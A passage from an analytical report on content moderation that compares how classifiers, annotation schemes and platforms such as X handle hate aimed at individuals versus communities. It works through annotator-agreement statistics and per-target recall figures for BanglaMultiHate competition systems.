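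Moderators need different information to judge attacks on individuals and attacks on communities. When a post attacks one person, they need to know who the target is, whether the target is a private individual, how the target knows the sender, and whether the contact was repeated or unwanted. Most of this information is not in the post. When a post attacks a community, moderators need to know whether it refers to a protected group and whether it attacks people or only a belief. The post often contains enough to decide, although moderators may need to know about slurs, stereotypes or coded language to interpret it.

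Blocking the sender, stopping repeated contact and saving the messages for the police can all help a person under attack. Deleting one message does little if the sender keeps opening new accounts. When a post attacks a community, blocking the sender does nothing for that community, because everyone else can still see the post. Removing the post or making it harder to find is more useful.

Since 2023, X has relied on a policy it called "Freedom of Speech, not Freedom of Reach", under which it makes some hateful content harder to find, as Axios reported in *Watchdog accuses X again of not moderating hate speech* (2023). On Waldron's account, this could reduce the harm to a group because fewer people would see the post. But it is a poor remedy for someone who has already received the message.

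A classifier that confuses the two targets can lead a moderator to take the wrong action. If it labels hate against Muslims as a quarrel between two users, the moderator may wait for a complaint from an individual victim when there isn't one. If it labels abuse of one person as hate against a community, the moderator may delete the post without checking whether its author is stalking that person.

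Still, the difference in remedies is easy to exaggerate, because a platform will often remove a dehumanizing post whichever policy it breaks. The target then mainly affects how fast moderators act and what else they do.

### Tools that score hate and harassment separately

OpenAI offers developers a free moderation model that scores text for several kinds of harm. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) defines harassment as harassing language "towards any target". It defines hate as content that promotes hatred based on race, gender, ethnicity, religion, nationality, sexual orientation, disability status or caste. Hateful content about other groups, such as chess players, counts as harassment.

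The definitions of "harassment" and "hate" separate texts by what the attack is based on, not by whether it targets an individual or a community. A developer who used the harassment score to count attacks on individuals would include insults to chess players as a group and might miss racist abuse of one person.

Hate and harassment each have a subcategory for threats. The definition of threatening hate mentions violence towards "the targeted group", so it is unclear how the model should treat a threat against one Muslim because of their religion. Threatening harassment covers threats to any target.

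OpenAI published these results for text:

| Category | AUPRC |
|---|---|
| Harassment | 0.832 |
| Threatening harassment | 0.637 |
| Hate | 0.790 |
| Threatening hate | 0.711 |

AUPRC is the area under the precision-recall curve, which evaluators draw by gradually lowering the threshold and plotting precision against recall at each step. A perfect model scores 1, while one that guesses at random scores about the category's share of the test set. High scores are therefore harder to reach in rare categories, and the lower scores for threats could partly reflect how few threats the test data contained. For the same reason, the table doesn't prove that the model is better at harassment than at hate. The results also date from September 2024.

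The model accepts images but scores hate and harassment only in text. A developer who wants to catch hateful memes would have to extract the words first, and would lose any meaning the picture adds.

Perspective API makes a similar division. A vendor directory's entry for the service, *Google (Jigsaw - Perspective API)*, lists insult, threat and identity attack among its separate scores. Google's definition of an insult covers negative comments towards a person or a group, while an identity attack targets someone because of their identity. Again, neither score shows whether the target is an individual or a community. The service stopped accepting new usage requests in February 2026 and will close at the end of the year, with no support for users moving to a replacement.

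The available categories follow the way platforms write their rules. That is sensible for enforcement, but the categories don't identify who is being attacked, so they can't be used to compare errors by target. Developers who need that information would have to add their own label.

### The October 2026 test of X

In October 2026, the Center for the Study of Organized Hate, an advocacy group in Washington, tested how X handles explicit hate against one community. For *X's Enforcement Gaps on Dehumanization and Threats of Violence Against Muslims* (2026), researchers used keyword queries in X's search tool to find 464 posts by accounts based in the United States, dated from January 10 to September 9, 2026.

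| Content | Posts | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Muslims described as vermin, a cancer, an infestation or similar | 194 | 42% |
| Calls to burn mosques | 160 | 34% |
| Calls to kill Muslims | 110 | 24% |

None of the posts used coded language or tried to evade detection. The researchers examined both proactive moderation, in which X finds and acts on a post without a complaint, and reactive moderation, in which it responds to a user's report. They reported all 464 posts to test the reactive stage. They concluded that X enforces its rules inconsistently.

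The test is good evidence that X's proactive moderation misses some very obvious hate. Searches for phrases such as "burn the mosques" turned up hundreds of posts that even a keyword filter could have sent to a moderator.

We can't calculate what share of these posts X misses from the 464 that the search found, because the search finds only posts that X has left up. If X had already deleted 50,000 similar posts, its miss rate would be under 1%. If it had deleted 464, the rate would be 50%. Rogers writes in *Content Moderation across Social Media Platforms* that platforms remove much content before publication and quietly reduce the visibility of more, so outsiders have trouble measuring how well they moderate.

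In a smaller test in March, the same group reported 30 anti-Muslim posts to X, which removed 11 (37%), according to the Center for the Study of Organized Hate's *Anti-Muslim Hate and Incitement Surges Online* (2026). With so few posts, the true removal rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 22% to 55%, even if the 30 were a random sample.

The advocacy group that ran the October test has an interest in finding failures, and it chose both the search terms and the posts. X disputed a similar 2023 test, in which the Center for Countering Digital Hate found 86% of reported posts still online after a week. Axios reported that X accused the center of "false claims" and of misrepresenting how many people had seen the posts. The researchers' choices matter less for the October test's most basic finding, because anyone can repeat a search for "burn the mosques".

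A day after the October test appeared, Britain's media regulator, Ofcom, said it was still worried about how X handles illegal hate and terrorist content, although the company had become faster at responding (The News International, *UK media watchdog warns X over illegal hate content*, 2026). In June, after riots in Belfast, Ofcom had reminded platforms of their duty to minimize hateful content (Cooper, *After Belfast riots, UK reminds social platforms they're obligated to remove hateful content*, 2026). But the posts in the test came from American accounts, and many of them are probably legal in the United States, so for those posts the test measures whether X follows its own rules.

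The October test also had no comparison set of attacks on individuals, so it doesn't show that X is worse at handling hate against communities. In June, X also refused to remove dozens of posts containing racist insults against individual British politicians, according to *Kako platforma X (ne)kažnjava rasizam i gdje je granica slobode govora* (L. K., 2026). To compare how X handles the two kinds of hate, researchers would need to report similar numbers of equally severe posts of each kind to X at the same time, and from accounts with similar histories.

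An annotator could label a call to burn mosques as an attack on an organization because the words name buildings, but burning a mosque threatens the people inside and Muslims in general. The Oversight Board's *Multiple Case Decision* (2025) dealt with a similar post, from the British riots of 2024, that called for people to smash mosques and set fire to buildings where migrants lived. The Board ruled that Meta should have taken it down. Meta's leniency towards attacks on institutions does not extend to calls for violence.

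### Can one attack have two victims?

The main objection to the distinction is that an identity-based attack on one person also harms the group. If a stranger calls Anna vermin because she is Catholic, other Catholics who see it can reasonably conclude that they might be next. An attack on the group can also harm individuals, as when Anna feels personally attacked by "Catholics are vermin". Waldron's own theory supports the objection, because the standing he wants to protect belongs to individual members of the group.

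An antisemitic insult can target a person and a community at once. JNS's *X removed none of reported posts using anti-Jewish Arabic slur* describes posts that call someone "you son of a Jew". The phrase is addressed to one person, but it works as an insult only if being Jewish is seen as shameful. CyberWell, a nonprofit that monitors antisemitism, reported a set of posts using the slur. TikTok removed 80% of them, Meta 59% and X none, although X limited the visibility of 15%.

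Many texts belong to more than one category, as the objection says, but that doesn't mean moderators can ignore the difference, because the same text can fall under both kinds of rule. In German law, inflammatory statements can count as insults as well as incitement, according to the legal journal JUSTICE (2021). Section 130 also covers attacks on individuals for belonging to a group. The next table applies German law and OpenAI's categories to some invented texts. The legal answers are only likely, since a court would consider the circumstances.

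| Text | German offence | OpenAI category |
|---|---|---|
| "Anna is an idiot", in a public post | insult (section 185) | harassment |
| "Anna is vermin, like every other Catholic", in a public post | insult, possibly also incitement (section 130) | hate, probably also harassment |
| "Catholics are vermin", in a public post | possibly incitement | hate |
| "Catholics are vermin", in an unwanted private message to Anna, who is Catholic | section 192a | hate |
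| "Chess players are vermin", in a public post | probably none | harassment |

"Catholics are vermin" appears twice, but the likely offence depends on who receives it. A moderator who knows the recipient can tell the two situations apart, but a classifier that processes only the text can't.

When a post attacks both a person and a community, moderators can protect the person from further contact and remove the post from public view. Evaluators can count such posts under both targets, but should also report them separately, because the overlap can hide part of the gap in recall between the two targets. Suppose 50 posts attack only a person, 30 attack only a community and 20 attack both, and a classifier finds 45, 18 and 16 of them respectively. Recall is then 87% (61/70) for all posts that attack a person and 68% (34/50) for all posts that attack a community, a gap of 19 points. Among posts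 with only one kind of target, recall is 90% for persons and 60% for communities, a gap of 30 points.

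## How annotators label the target

Evaluators can separate attacks on individuals from attacks on communities, or count the posts that attack both, only if annotators recorded the difference. Every dataset has a labelling scheme, which is a set of questions about each text and the answers annotators may choose from. Some schemes record who is attacked, some record the basis for the attack, and some mix the two. Schemes also differ in how many answers an annotator may give. These choices determine which of a classifier's answers count as errors.

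### OLID's three steps

Zampieri, Malmasi and colleagues (2019), in *Predicting the Type and Target of Offensive Posts in Social Media*, introduced the Offensive Language Identification Dataset (OLID), a collection of 14,100 English tweets. Crowd workers labelled each tweet in up to three steps:

1. Is the tweet offensive? Swearing, insults and threats all count. If the answer is no, the annotator stops.
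2. Does the offence have a target? If the tweet only swears, the annotator stops.
3. Is the target an individual, a group or something else? "Other" covers organizations, situations, events and issues.

This produced 4,640 offensive tweets, of which 2,507 attack individuals, 1,152 attack groups, 430 attack something else and 551 have no target.

OLID's "group" is broader than a community. Its members can share an ethnicity or a religion, but also a political affiliation or any "other common characteristic". In one tweet with this label, the writer asks what is wrong with "these idiots" without indicating what they have in common. Zampieri and colleagues note that people often call insults to individuals cyberbullying and many insults to groups hate speech. But OLID, like the 2017 typology of Waseem and colleagues, does not record what an attack is based on, such as ethnicity or religion.

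OLID's researchers found tweets by searching for phrases such as "he is", "she is" and "you are", which tend to turn up remarks about one person. They dropped "they are" after a trial because only 5.9% of the tweets containing it were offensive. Half of the final dataset came from political searches, including "liberals", "conservatives" and "MAGA", so many of the targeted groups are probably political camps. High recall on OLID's group-targeted tweets would therefore be weak evidence that a classifier detects hatred of Muslims or disabled people.

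*SemEval-2020 Task 12* (2020), the overview of a multilingual competition, uses the same three steps. Its definition of a group no longer mentions political affiliation, but it keeps "other common characteristics", so liberals could still count as a group.

### Identities, affiliations and persons

Vidgen, Nguyen and colleagues (2021), in *Introducing CAD*, divide abuse differently. Their Contextual Abuse Dataset contains about 25,000 posts and comments from Reddit, and has three labels for abuse:

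- *Identity-directed* abuse attacks a social category such as a religion, race, gender, disability or class.
- *Affiliation-directed* abuse attacks a "(more or less) voluntary association with a collective", for example Republicans or doctors.
- *Person-directed* abuse attacks an identifiable person, who either takes part in the conversation or is someone outside it.

Three more labels cover neutral text, replies that challenge abuse, and slurs used without hate. OLID has a single label for groups, whereas this scheme labels attacks on Muslims differently from attacks on liberals. However, it has no obvious label for an attack on a company.

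Two annotators with four weeks of training read each conversation in order and labelled every entry independently. They discussed each disagreement with an expert, who reviewed all the labels at the end. The annotators also marked the abusive words and noted whether they had needed earlier messages to decide, for instance to find out who "they" referred to. They needed earlier messages for roughly 25% to 32% of the abuse labels.

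An entry can have several labels, and 10.5% of the non-neutral entries in the training set had more than one. A slur against a user can count as both identity-directed and person-directed, which OLID doesn't allow. But the two labels don't show how the attacks are connected. "Anna is vermin, like every other Catholic" and "Anna is an idiot, and Catholics are vermin" would get the same pair, although only the first attacks Anna for her religion.

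Context also affects classifiers' errors. Vidgen and colleagues trained a BERT classifier that processed each entry without the earlier messages. It found 60.1% of identity-directed abuse when the annotators had needed only the entry itself, but 25.3% when they had needed the conversation. If attacks on one kind of target depend on context more often, the missing conversation will make a classifier appear worse at recognizing attacks on that target.

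### Schemes that allow several grounds

*Targeted Identity Group Prediction in Hate Speech Corpora* (Sachdeva, Barreto and colleagues, 2022) uses a dataset of 50,070 comments from Reddit, YouTube and Twitter that 11,143 annotators labelled. The annotators answered whether each comment was "directed at or about any individuals or groups based on" eight characteristics: race or ethnicity, religion, national origin or citizenship status, gender, sexual orientation, age, disability and political identity. They could choose several or none, and then specify the groups, such as Muslims or Jews.

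This labeling scheme is almost the reverse of OLID's. The answers record in detail the ground for an attack, such as race, but the words "individuals or groups" combine two kinds of target that OLID separates. A racist attack on one user gets the same label as a racist attack on everyone of that race.

The question also covers supportive comments. "I love my Muslim neighbours" would count as directed at people based on religion, so evaluators have to pick out the hateful comments before they compute recall by target. Sachdeva and colleagues point out that the labels also can't distinguish an attack on Black women from a comment that attacks a Black person and, separately, a woman, because annotators choose race and gender in both cases.

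*THOS* (Almohaimeed, Almohaimeed and colleagues, 2023) lists "individuals" as a target alongside country, religion, ethnicity and politics, and lets annotators choose more than one. A tweet accusing a man in Washington of flattering China, for example, gets both "individual" and "country". Of the 3,669 tweets about individuals, 1,388 (38%) have at least one other label. This overlap is probably higher than on Twitter as a whole, because the researchers searched for names of countries, religions and ethnic groups combined with words such as "all" and "most". The experts who labelled the tweets could skip unclear ones, which makes the labels cleaner but removes some of the cases a classifier would find hardest.

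When annotators can assign several labels, researchers must decide how to handle disagreements. Zaghouani and Biswas (2025), in *An Annotated Corpus of Arabic Tweets for Hate Speech Analysis*, kept every target that any annotator named. This preserves minority views, but one careless annotator can add a false target. They report an agreement score of 0.71 for targets in the abstract, but later say they did not measure this agreement because they had combined the labels.

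### BanglaMultiHate

*LLM-Based Multi-Task Bangla Hate Speech Detection* (Hasan, Alam and colleagues, 2025) presents a dataset with separate labels for individuals, organizations and communities. *Overview of BLP-2025 Task 1* (Hasan, Alam and colleagues, 2025) describes a competition in which more than 20 teams submitted classifiers for these labels.

The BanglaMultiHate dataset consists of 50,746 YouTube comments in Bangla, mainly on videos from the news channel Somoy TV. The researchers removed duplicates and comments written in the Latin alphabet. They then recruited 35 undergraduates who were native Bangla speakers, and three of them labelled each comment independently. The majority decided the final label, and the team held meetings to resolve persistent disagreements.

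Annotators first chose one type of hate: abusive, political, profane, religious, sexist or none. If they chose "none", the target automatically became "none" too. Otherwise they chose one of five targets:

| Target | Definition | Example, in translation |
|---|---|---|
| Community | "a specific racial, ethnic, gender, or religious group" | "People from this community are not trustworthy" |
| Individual | "a specific person, either by name or implication" | A comment calling Sheikh Hasina, a former prime minister of Bangladesh, a thief |
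| Organization | "specific companies, governmental bodies, or any formal group" | "Somoy television seems to be government's" |
| Society | "societal norms, values, or general community practices" | "Italians do not get food, they will increase birth rate again" |
| None | "ambiguous, or completely neutral or positive" | |

The example for "society" attacks Italians, who seem to be an ethnic or national group and therefore a community. Perhaps the researchers saw it as a criticism of how many children people have, since the definition mentions "general community practices". But hostile remarks about an ethnic group are very often about its practices. *Do We Still Need Humans in the Loop* (2026), which compares human and LLM annotators on TikTok comments, notes that labelling gets harder when it involves distinguishing hostility to a group from criticism of a policy, and the "society" label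 requires a similar distinction.

The two classes are similar in size, with 3,113 comments labeled "society" and 3,732 labeled "community", so the unclear boundary between them could matter a lot. If one in five of the "society" comments really attacked a community, the community class would be missing about 620 comments, or one in seven of those that belong in it. Evaluators can check how much this affects a classifier by computing recall with the two classes separate and then merged.

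Other boundaries are unclear too. The guidelines give "All political leaders are thieves" as an example of political hate, but political leaders are neither a formal group nor a racial, ethnic, gender or religious one. The definition of a community doesn't mention disability or sexual orientation. The example for "organization" only suggests that a television channel favours the government, which most definitions would not count as hate.

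The label "None" covers both texts that attack nobody and texts whose target is ambiguous. Of the 30,347 comments with this label, 28,603 have no hate type and 1,744 have one. If a classifier names a target for one of those 1,744, it may have found a real target that the annotators couldn't agree on, but its answer will still count as an error.

Hasan and colleagues also describe the individual label in two ways. Their table defines it as covering any attack on a specific person, but their summary of the guidelines limits the label to attacks "without reference to group identity". Under the narrower definition, a sexist attack on one woman shouldn't be labelled "individual".

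### Attacked party and ground in the same table

The annotators evidently didn't apply the narrower version consistently. These are the 15,568 training comments with a hate type:

| Type of hate | Community | Individual | Organization | Society | None | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abusive | 1,521 | 3,340 | 1,510 | 1,118 | 723 | 8,212 |
| Political | 404 | 935 | 1,896 | 745 | 247 | 4,227 |
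| Profane | 399 | 1,182 | 385 | 183 | 182 | 2,331 |
| Religious | 283 | 119 | 51 | 147 | 76 | 676 |
| Sexist | 28 | 70 | 4 | 12 | 8 | 122 |

Of the 122 sexist comments, 70 attack an individual and 28 attack a community. Of the 676 comments with religious hate, more attack a community (283) than an individual (119). So a developer can't tell whether a comment attacks an individual or a community from the type of hate alone. Treating all sexist comments as attacks on a community would mislabel most of them.

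Knowing who a comment attacks doesn't establish the grounds for the attack either, such as religion or sex. Only 189 of the 5,646 comments against individuals, about 3%, are labeled as religious hate or sexism. A classifier could miss all of them and still find 97% of the hate against individuals. Recall on individuals in this dataset therefore mostly measures how well a classifier finds personal insults, swearing and political hostility.

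However, the types don't fully record the grounds on which a comment attacks its target. They have no option for race or ethnicity, so a racist comment probably ends up as "abusive" or "profane". More than half of the comments against communities are "abusive", and the table can't show how many of those are racist. Annotators also had to choose a single type, so the label for a comment attacking a Muslim woman for both her religion and her sex would record only one of the two.

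The guidelines define "profane" as swearing "without targeting anyone specifically", but 2,149 of the 2,331 profane comments have a target. The guidelines' example, "Son of a pig, you got guts", also addresses someone as "you". The annotators seem to have used the label for swearing at people as well as for swearing in general.

### What an agreement score of 0.79 means

Hasan and colleagues report agreement as Fleiss' kappa, which compares how often annotators agree with how often they would agree by chance. Suppose *n* annotators label each of *N* texts, and *n*ᵢⱼ of them give text *i* the label *j*. The calculation has four steps:

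- For each text, find the share of annotator pairs that agree: Pᵢ = Σⱼ nᵢⱼ(nᵢⱼ − 1) / [n(n − 1)].
- Average these shares over all *N* texts to get the observed agreement, Pₒ.
- Find each label's share of all the labels given, pⱼ, and add up the squares to get the chance agreement: Pₑ = Σⱼ pⱼ².
- Compute κ = (Pₒ − Pₑ) / (1 − Pₑ).

With three annotators, Pᵢ is 1 if all of them agree, 1/3 if only two agree and 0 if they all differ. Kappa is 1 for perfect agreement, 0 for agreement at chance level and negative for agreement below it.

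For BanglaMultiHate, kappa was 0.71 for the type of hate, 0.84 for severity and 0.79 for the target. Hasan and colleagues describe values from 0.61 to 0.80 as "substantial" agreement, following a scale from 1977. The scale's cut-offs are a matter of opinion, and kappa also depends on the number of labels and how common each label is.

The agreement score of 0.79 includes comments for which nobody chose a target. Whenever two annotators both decided that a comment contained no hate, the rule counted them as agreeing on the target too. This raises the score, and kappa's correction for chance removes only part of the increase.

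In the published totals, about 60% of all comments have the target "none", 16% an individual, 11% an organization, 7% a community and 6% society. These shares give a rough estimate of 40% for chance agreement, so a kappa of 0.79 implies that pairs of annotators agreed about 87% of the time.

Suppose the annotators agreed perfectly on the 56.4% of comments without a hate type. All the disagreement would fall on the remaining 43.6%, where pairs of annotators would agree 71.3% of the time. Chance agreement among those comments is about 0.248, because the targets are more evenly spread. Kappa for the hateful comments alone would be (0.713 − 0.248) / (1 − 0.248), or about 0.62.

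A kappa of about 0.62 on the hateful comments is close to the worst case. Given the kappa of 0.71 for type, the annotators surely also disagreed about whether some comments were hateful, and those disagreements usually lead to different target labels too. The more of the target disagreement came from this source, the better the annotators agreed about who was under attack. Kappa on the hateful comments could therefore be higher than 0.62, and the comments without hate may raise the reported score by as much as 0.17. It is sensible to record no target for a harmless comment, but anyone comparing errors on individuals and communities needs the agreement on hateful comments, and calculating it requires each annotator's votes.

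OLID has a similar problem. Two crowd workers gave a tweet identical labels on all three levels about 60% of the time, but a tweet that both considered inoffensive required only one matching answer, and about two-thirds of the tweets were labeled inoffensive. Zampieri and colleagues also report a kappa of 0.83, but it comes from 21 trial tweets and covers only whether they were offensive, so it isn't evidence that people agreed about targets.

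In the Contextual Abuse Dataset, kappa was 0.513 for person-directed and 0.453 for affiliation-directed abuse. For identity-directed abuse, the paper gives 0.419 in the text and 0.498 in a table. These scores are much lower than 0.79, but the final labels aren't necessarily worse, because the annotators later discussed every disagreement.

Agreement can also depend on the characteristic targeted. Sachdeva and colleagues measure agreement with Krippendorff's alpha, which is similar to kappa but can handle a varying number of annotators per text. Alpha was 0.797 for religion and 0.672 for race, but only 0.341 for age. If a classifier does badly on ageist abuse in this dataset, part of the reason may be that annotators couldn't agree on which comments were about age.

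### Experts, crowd workers and a language model

Some researchers now use language models to label data as well as to classify it. Barbarestani, Maks and Vossen (2025), in *Understanding and Analyzing Inappropriately Targeting Language in Online Discourse*, compared three kinds of annotator on conversations from forums that Reddit had banned. Crowd workers and a model labelled 498 conversations, and the three researchers, acting as experts, labelled 39 of them. The model, which the paper calls ChatGPT, was text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3 from 2022.

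Annotators decided whether each comment inappropriately targeted anyone, whether the target was inside or outside the conversation, and which categories applied. The categories included "famous individual," gender and religion, and annotators could choose several.

The experts' own agreement on whether a comment targeted anyone was moderate, with a kappa of 0.58 (using a version of kappa for two annotators). The crowd workers' majority verdict agreed with the experts' final verdict equally well, at 0.58, while the model reached 0.40. The table shows some of the results for the comments that the experts labelled:

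| Label | Comments per expert, on average | Comments labelled by the model | Kappa, model and experts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Any target | 133.7 | 188 | 0.40 |
| Inside the conversation | 70.3 | 9 | 0.09 |
| Outside the conversation | 59.7 | 179 | 0.08 |
| Sexual orientation | 32.7 | 33 | 0.66 |
| Gender | 24.3 | 25 | 0.06 |
| Disability | 20.7 | 1 | −0.015 |
| Famous individual | 9.3 | 1 | 0 |

All the kappas below the first row cover only comments that both the model and the experts considered targeting.

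The kappa of 0 for famous individuals rests on very little data. The model gave the label to only one comment, about the singer Demi Lovato. The experts thought that comment targeted nobody, so the comparison excluded it, and kappa is always 0 when one side never uses a label that the other does. The model missed the roughly nine comments that an expert would typically have labelled, which suggests a weakness, but even a model that normally finds a quarter of such attacks would have a reasonable chance of missing all nine. For whole conversations, kappa was −0.05.

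In one of the missed comments, the writer complained about "he", apparently meaning Donald Trump. The model detected the attack but mislabeled its target as "other". The crowd workers did much better on famous individuals, agreeing with the experts at a kappa of 0.695.

There is stronger evidence that the model was poor at identifying who was in the conversation. It labelled 179 of its 188 targets as outside the conversation, while the experts labelled more than half of theirs as inside it. A model that does this would be a poor choice for labelling hate aimed at individuals, since many insults are aimed at the person the writer is answering.

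In the row for gender, the model and the experts used the label almost equally often but mostly for different comments, so similar totals don't show that they agreed.

We can learn little about current models from these results. *From Triage to Impact* (2026), a dataset of Persian hate speech, compares human labels with labels from Google's Gemini. For the targeted group, the micro-F1 was 82.0 out of 100 between two human annotators and 94.0 between humans and Gemini. Gemini isn't necessarily more reliable than a person, since a model can agree with people by sharing their mistakes. The macro-F1 between the human annotators was only 69.3, which suggests they agreed less about the rarer groups.

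Newer models may also apply different standards to different groups. *Rating the Raters* (2026) estimates how readily LLMs label a comment as hateful, depending on the identity group it targets. For some groups, the models consistently did so more readily than expected. A classifier trained on an LLM's labels may learn the same difference, and a test set labelled by that LLM won't reveal it.

### One label or several?

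Single labels are easier to use because each text appears once in the confusion matrix, and every error on the target of a hateful text is either a missed detection or target confusion. Single labels work well when few texts attack more than one party. But when a text attacks two, a classifier can correctly identify one of them and still be marked wrong because the annotators chose the other.

Suppose 100 posts each attack both a person and a community, and annotators who must choose one label mark 60 "individual" and 40 "community". A classifier that always answers "community" would have 60 cases of target confusion, although every answer is partly right. If the annotators could apply both labels, the same classifier would have 100% recall on communities and 0% on individuals, which shows much more clearly that it misses the attacks on individuals.

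When annotators can give multiple labels, they can forget to choose a second target, and the final labels depend on how their answers are combined. If one annotator chooses only the person, another only the community and a third both, each target has two votes out of three, so a majority vote records both targets although only one annotator chose both. Classifiers trained on such data can also choose too many labels. On the Contextual Abuse Dataset, BERT gave too many in 9.2% of cases and too few in 1.1%. It labelled 5.4% of entries as both neutral and something else, which the scheme forbids.

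The next table lists some errors that evaluators should expect from each scheme.

| Scheme | Likely problem in an error analysis |
|---|---|
| OLID | Errors on organizations disappear into "other", which has only 35 tweets in the test set, so one tweet changes recall by almost three points. |
| Contextual Abuse Dataset | A classifier without the conversation misses abuse that annotators could recognize only in context. |
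| Sachdeva and colleagues | Evaluators can compare religions or genders, but not attacks on individuals with attacks on communities. |
| Zaghouani and Biswas | A classifier appears to miss a target that only one annotator saw. |
| BanglaMultiHate | A classifier that labels an attack on Italians "community" can be marked wrong because the annotators chose "society". |

Allowing multiple target labels is worth the extra work when comparing classifiers' errors by target, provided that researchers record the attacked party and the ground for the attack in separate fields and publish each annotator's answers. Evaluators could then exclude texts on which the annotators disagreed and check whether error rates still differ between individuals and communities. With an existing single-label dataset, they can take a random sample of the texts where the classifier seems to have confused targets and have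 people relabel them, allowing several targets. If many of the classifier's answers turn out to be acceptable, the original difference in error rates came partly from the labels.

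## Errors broken down by individual, organization and community

BanglaMultiHate's target labels make it well suited to comparing errors by target. In the BLP-2025 competition, teams trained their systems on 35,522 of its comments. The organizers, Hasan and colleagues, ranked the systems on another 10,200 comments by micro-F1, which equals accuracy when each comment has one target label. In the target task, the winner scored 73.56% and the tenth-place team 72.69%. Labeling every comment "none" would score 59.74%.

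By this measure, the top ten systems score almost the same. At least three teams published enough detail to compute recall by target, and all three of their systems recognized attacks on individuals far more often than attacks on communities.

### One system's confusion matrix

The team Gradient Masters took third place in the target task with 73.28%. In *Gradient Masters at BLP-2025 Task 1*, Hoque, Rahman and Hossain (2025) examine the errors of another of the team's systems, a fine-tuned version of MuRIL-large, Google's model for Indian languages. This system scored slightly higher, at 73.44%. The table shows how it classified the 4,107 test comments that have a target.

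| Human label | Comments | Right target | Labelled "none" | Wrong target | Recall |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Individual | 1,571 | 1,016 | 426 | 129 | 64.7% |
| Organization | 1,152 | 647 | 288 | 217 | 56.2% |
| Community | 759 | 313 | 266 | 180 | 41.2% |
| Society | 625 | 233 | 234 | 158 | 37.3% |
| All four | 4,107 | 2,209 | 1,214 | 684 | 53.8% |

The other 6,093 comments have the label "none". The classifier got 5,282 of them right (86.7%) and gave the remaining 811 a target.

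The classifier labelled 7,491 of the 10,200 comments correctly (73.44%), but 5,282 of those correct answers were "none". For comments that attack somebody, it identified the right target only slightly more than half the time. Macro recall, which counts each of the five classes equally, is (86.7 + 64.7 + 56.2 + 41.2 + 37.3) / 5, or about 57%.

Chance affects the smaller classes more. For a recall *p* measured on *n* comments, an approximate 95% confidence interval is p ± 1.96 × √(p(1 − p)/n), which gives 62.3% to 67.0% for individuals, 37.7% to 44.7% for communities, and 33.5% to 41.1% for society. The gap between individuals and communities is far too large to be due to chance, but the order of communities and society could easily change with another set of comments. The intervals account only for chance in which comments were in the test set, not for annotators' mistakes or the somewhat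 different model a second training run would produce.

### Missed detection and target confusion

A classifier can fail on an attack on a community by labeling it "none" (a missed detection) or by assigning it another target (target confusion). Recall is the share of comments that received any target multiplied by the share of those that received the right one. For communities, 493 of 759 comments received a target (65.0%) and 313 of those 493 received the right one (63.5%), so recall was 41.2%.

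| Human label | Received some target | Of those, received the right one |
|---|---|---|
| Individual | 72.9% | 88.7% |
| Organization | 75.0% | 74.9% |
| Community | 65.0% | 63.5% |
| Society | 62.6% | 59.6% |

Recall on communities is 23.4 percentage points lower than on individuals. Missed detections account for 7.9 of those points and target confusion for the other 15.5, about two-thirds of the gap. If the classifier had assigned some target to community comments as often as it did to individual ones, but had still confused targets at its usual rate, recall on communities would have been 46%. If it had instead named the right target as reliably as it did for individuals, recall would have been 58%.

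The classifier assigned a target to hate aimed at organizations slightly more often than to hate aimed at individuals, so its lower recall for organizations comes entirely from choosing the wrong type of target. It labeled 111 of these 217 errors "individual".

The 88.7% for individuals is partly due to their being the most common target in this dataset. When a classifier cannot distinguish between several possible targets, it does best by guessing the most common one. That guess is correct for many attacks on individuals but wrong for attacks on organizations and communities.

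The "none" label also covers hateful comments without a clear target. Hasan and colleagues count 342 of these in the test set. When the classifier labels an attack on a community "none", it may have treated the comment as harmless or as hateful with an unclear target. The 266 missed detections are therefore an upper limit on how many attacks on communities it treated as harmless. A platform could check this by running a second classifier that predicts only whether a comment is hateful. Likewise, up to 342 of the 811 false alarms may be hateful comments.

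Some of the target confusion may come from the labels, particularly the blurry boundary between "community" and "society". If every wrong target assigned to a comment in one of these classes had been the other class, merging them would raise their joint recall to 884 of 1,384 (64%), nearly the figure for individuals. Merging can't recover the other 500 comments, which Hoque and colleagues' classifier labelled "none". The real figure is probably well below 64%, because classifiers confuse communities with other targets too. Saha, Asib and Hoque (2025) report in *Retriv at BLP-2025 Task 1* that their system often labelled attacks on communities and society as "none" or "individual".

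Other errors involve ambiguous text. Saha and colleagues' system labelled "Your politics is ridiculous" as an attack on a community, while the annotators had chosen "organization". Either label seems reasonable without knowing who "your" refers to.

### Three systems with almost the same score

Hasan and Mahim (2025), in *TeamHateMate at BLP Task1*, report recall by target for the winning system. Nabil, Kabir and colleagues (2025), in *NSU_MILab at BLP-2025 Task 1*, give the number of errors for each target, from which recall can be calculated. Their competition entry came seventeenth, but they later improved the system, and the figures below are consistent with the improved version.

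| | Hoque and colleagues | Hasan and Mahim | Nabil and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accuracy | 73.4% | 73.6% | 73.5% |
| Recall, individual | 64.7% | 62.1% | 64.7% |
| Recall, organization | 56.2% | 59.4% | 59.2% |
| Recall, community | 41.2% | 43.6% | 48.7% |
| Recall, society | 37.3% | 39.8% | 42.6% |
| Recall, none | 86.7% | 86.4% | 84.8% |

The order of the four targets is the same in all three systems. But recall on communities differs by 7.5 points between two systems whose accuracy differs by less than a tenth of a point. Nabil and colleagues' system found 57 more attacks on communities than Hoque and colleagues', 35 more on organizations and 33 more on society. It also assigned a target to 118 more of the comments labelled "none". These differences almost cancel out, leaving it only seven correct answers ahead, so the leaderboard doesn't help a platform choose between the two.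 A platform that worries about missing hate against communities should prefer Nabil and colleagues' system, but one that worries about flagging harmless comments might not.

The difference may come partly from the way Nabil and colleagues trained their models. Ordinary training uses a loss of −log(p) for each comment, where *p* is the probability that the model gives to the correct label. They used focal loss instead:

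Focal loss = −α(1 − p)^γ × log(p)

The factor (1 − p)^γ shrinks the loss for comments that the model confidently gets right. With γ = 2, a common choice, a comment whose correct label gets a probability p of 0.9 keeps 1% of its loss, and one at 0.3 keeps 49%. Training then depends less on the thousands of easy "none" comments. However, the system also averages the probabilities of four different models, and Nabil and colleagues don't report results for the same system without focal loss, so we can't tell how much of the improvement comes from focal loss.

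Nabil and colleagues' system misclassified 51% of attacks on communities and 35% of attacks on individuals. They call the community class "relatively more stable" because it had fewer errors (389 against 555), but the test set has only half as many attacks on communities as on individuals. The same passage reports 89 errors on sexist comments, although the test set has only 29 such comments, so that count must be wrong. The counts for targets look reliable, since their total is almost exactly what the accuracy reported elsewhere in the paper implies.

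### Harder to recognize, or only rarer?

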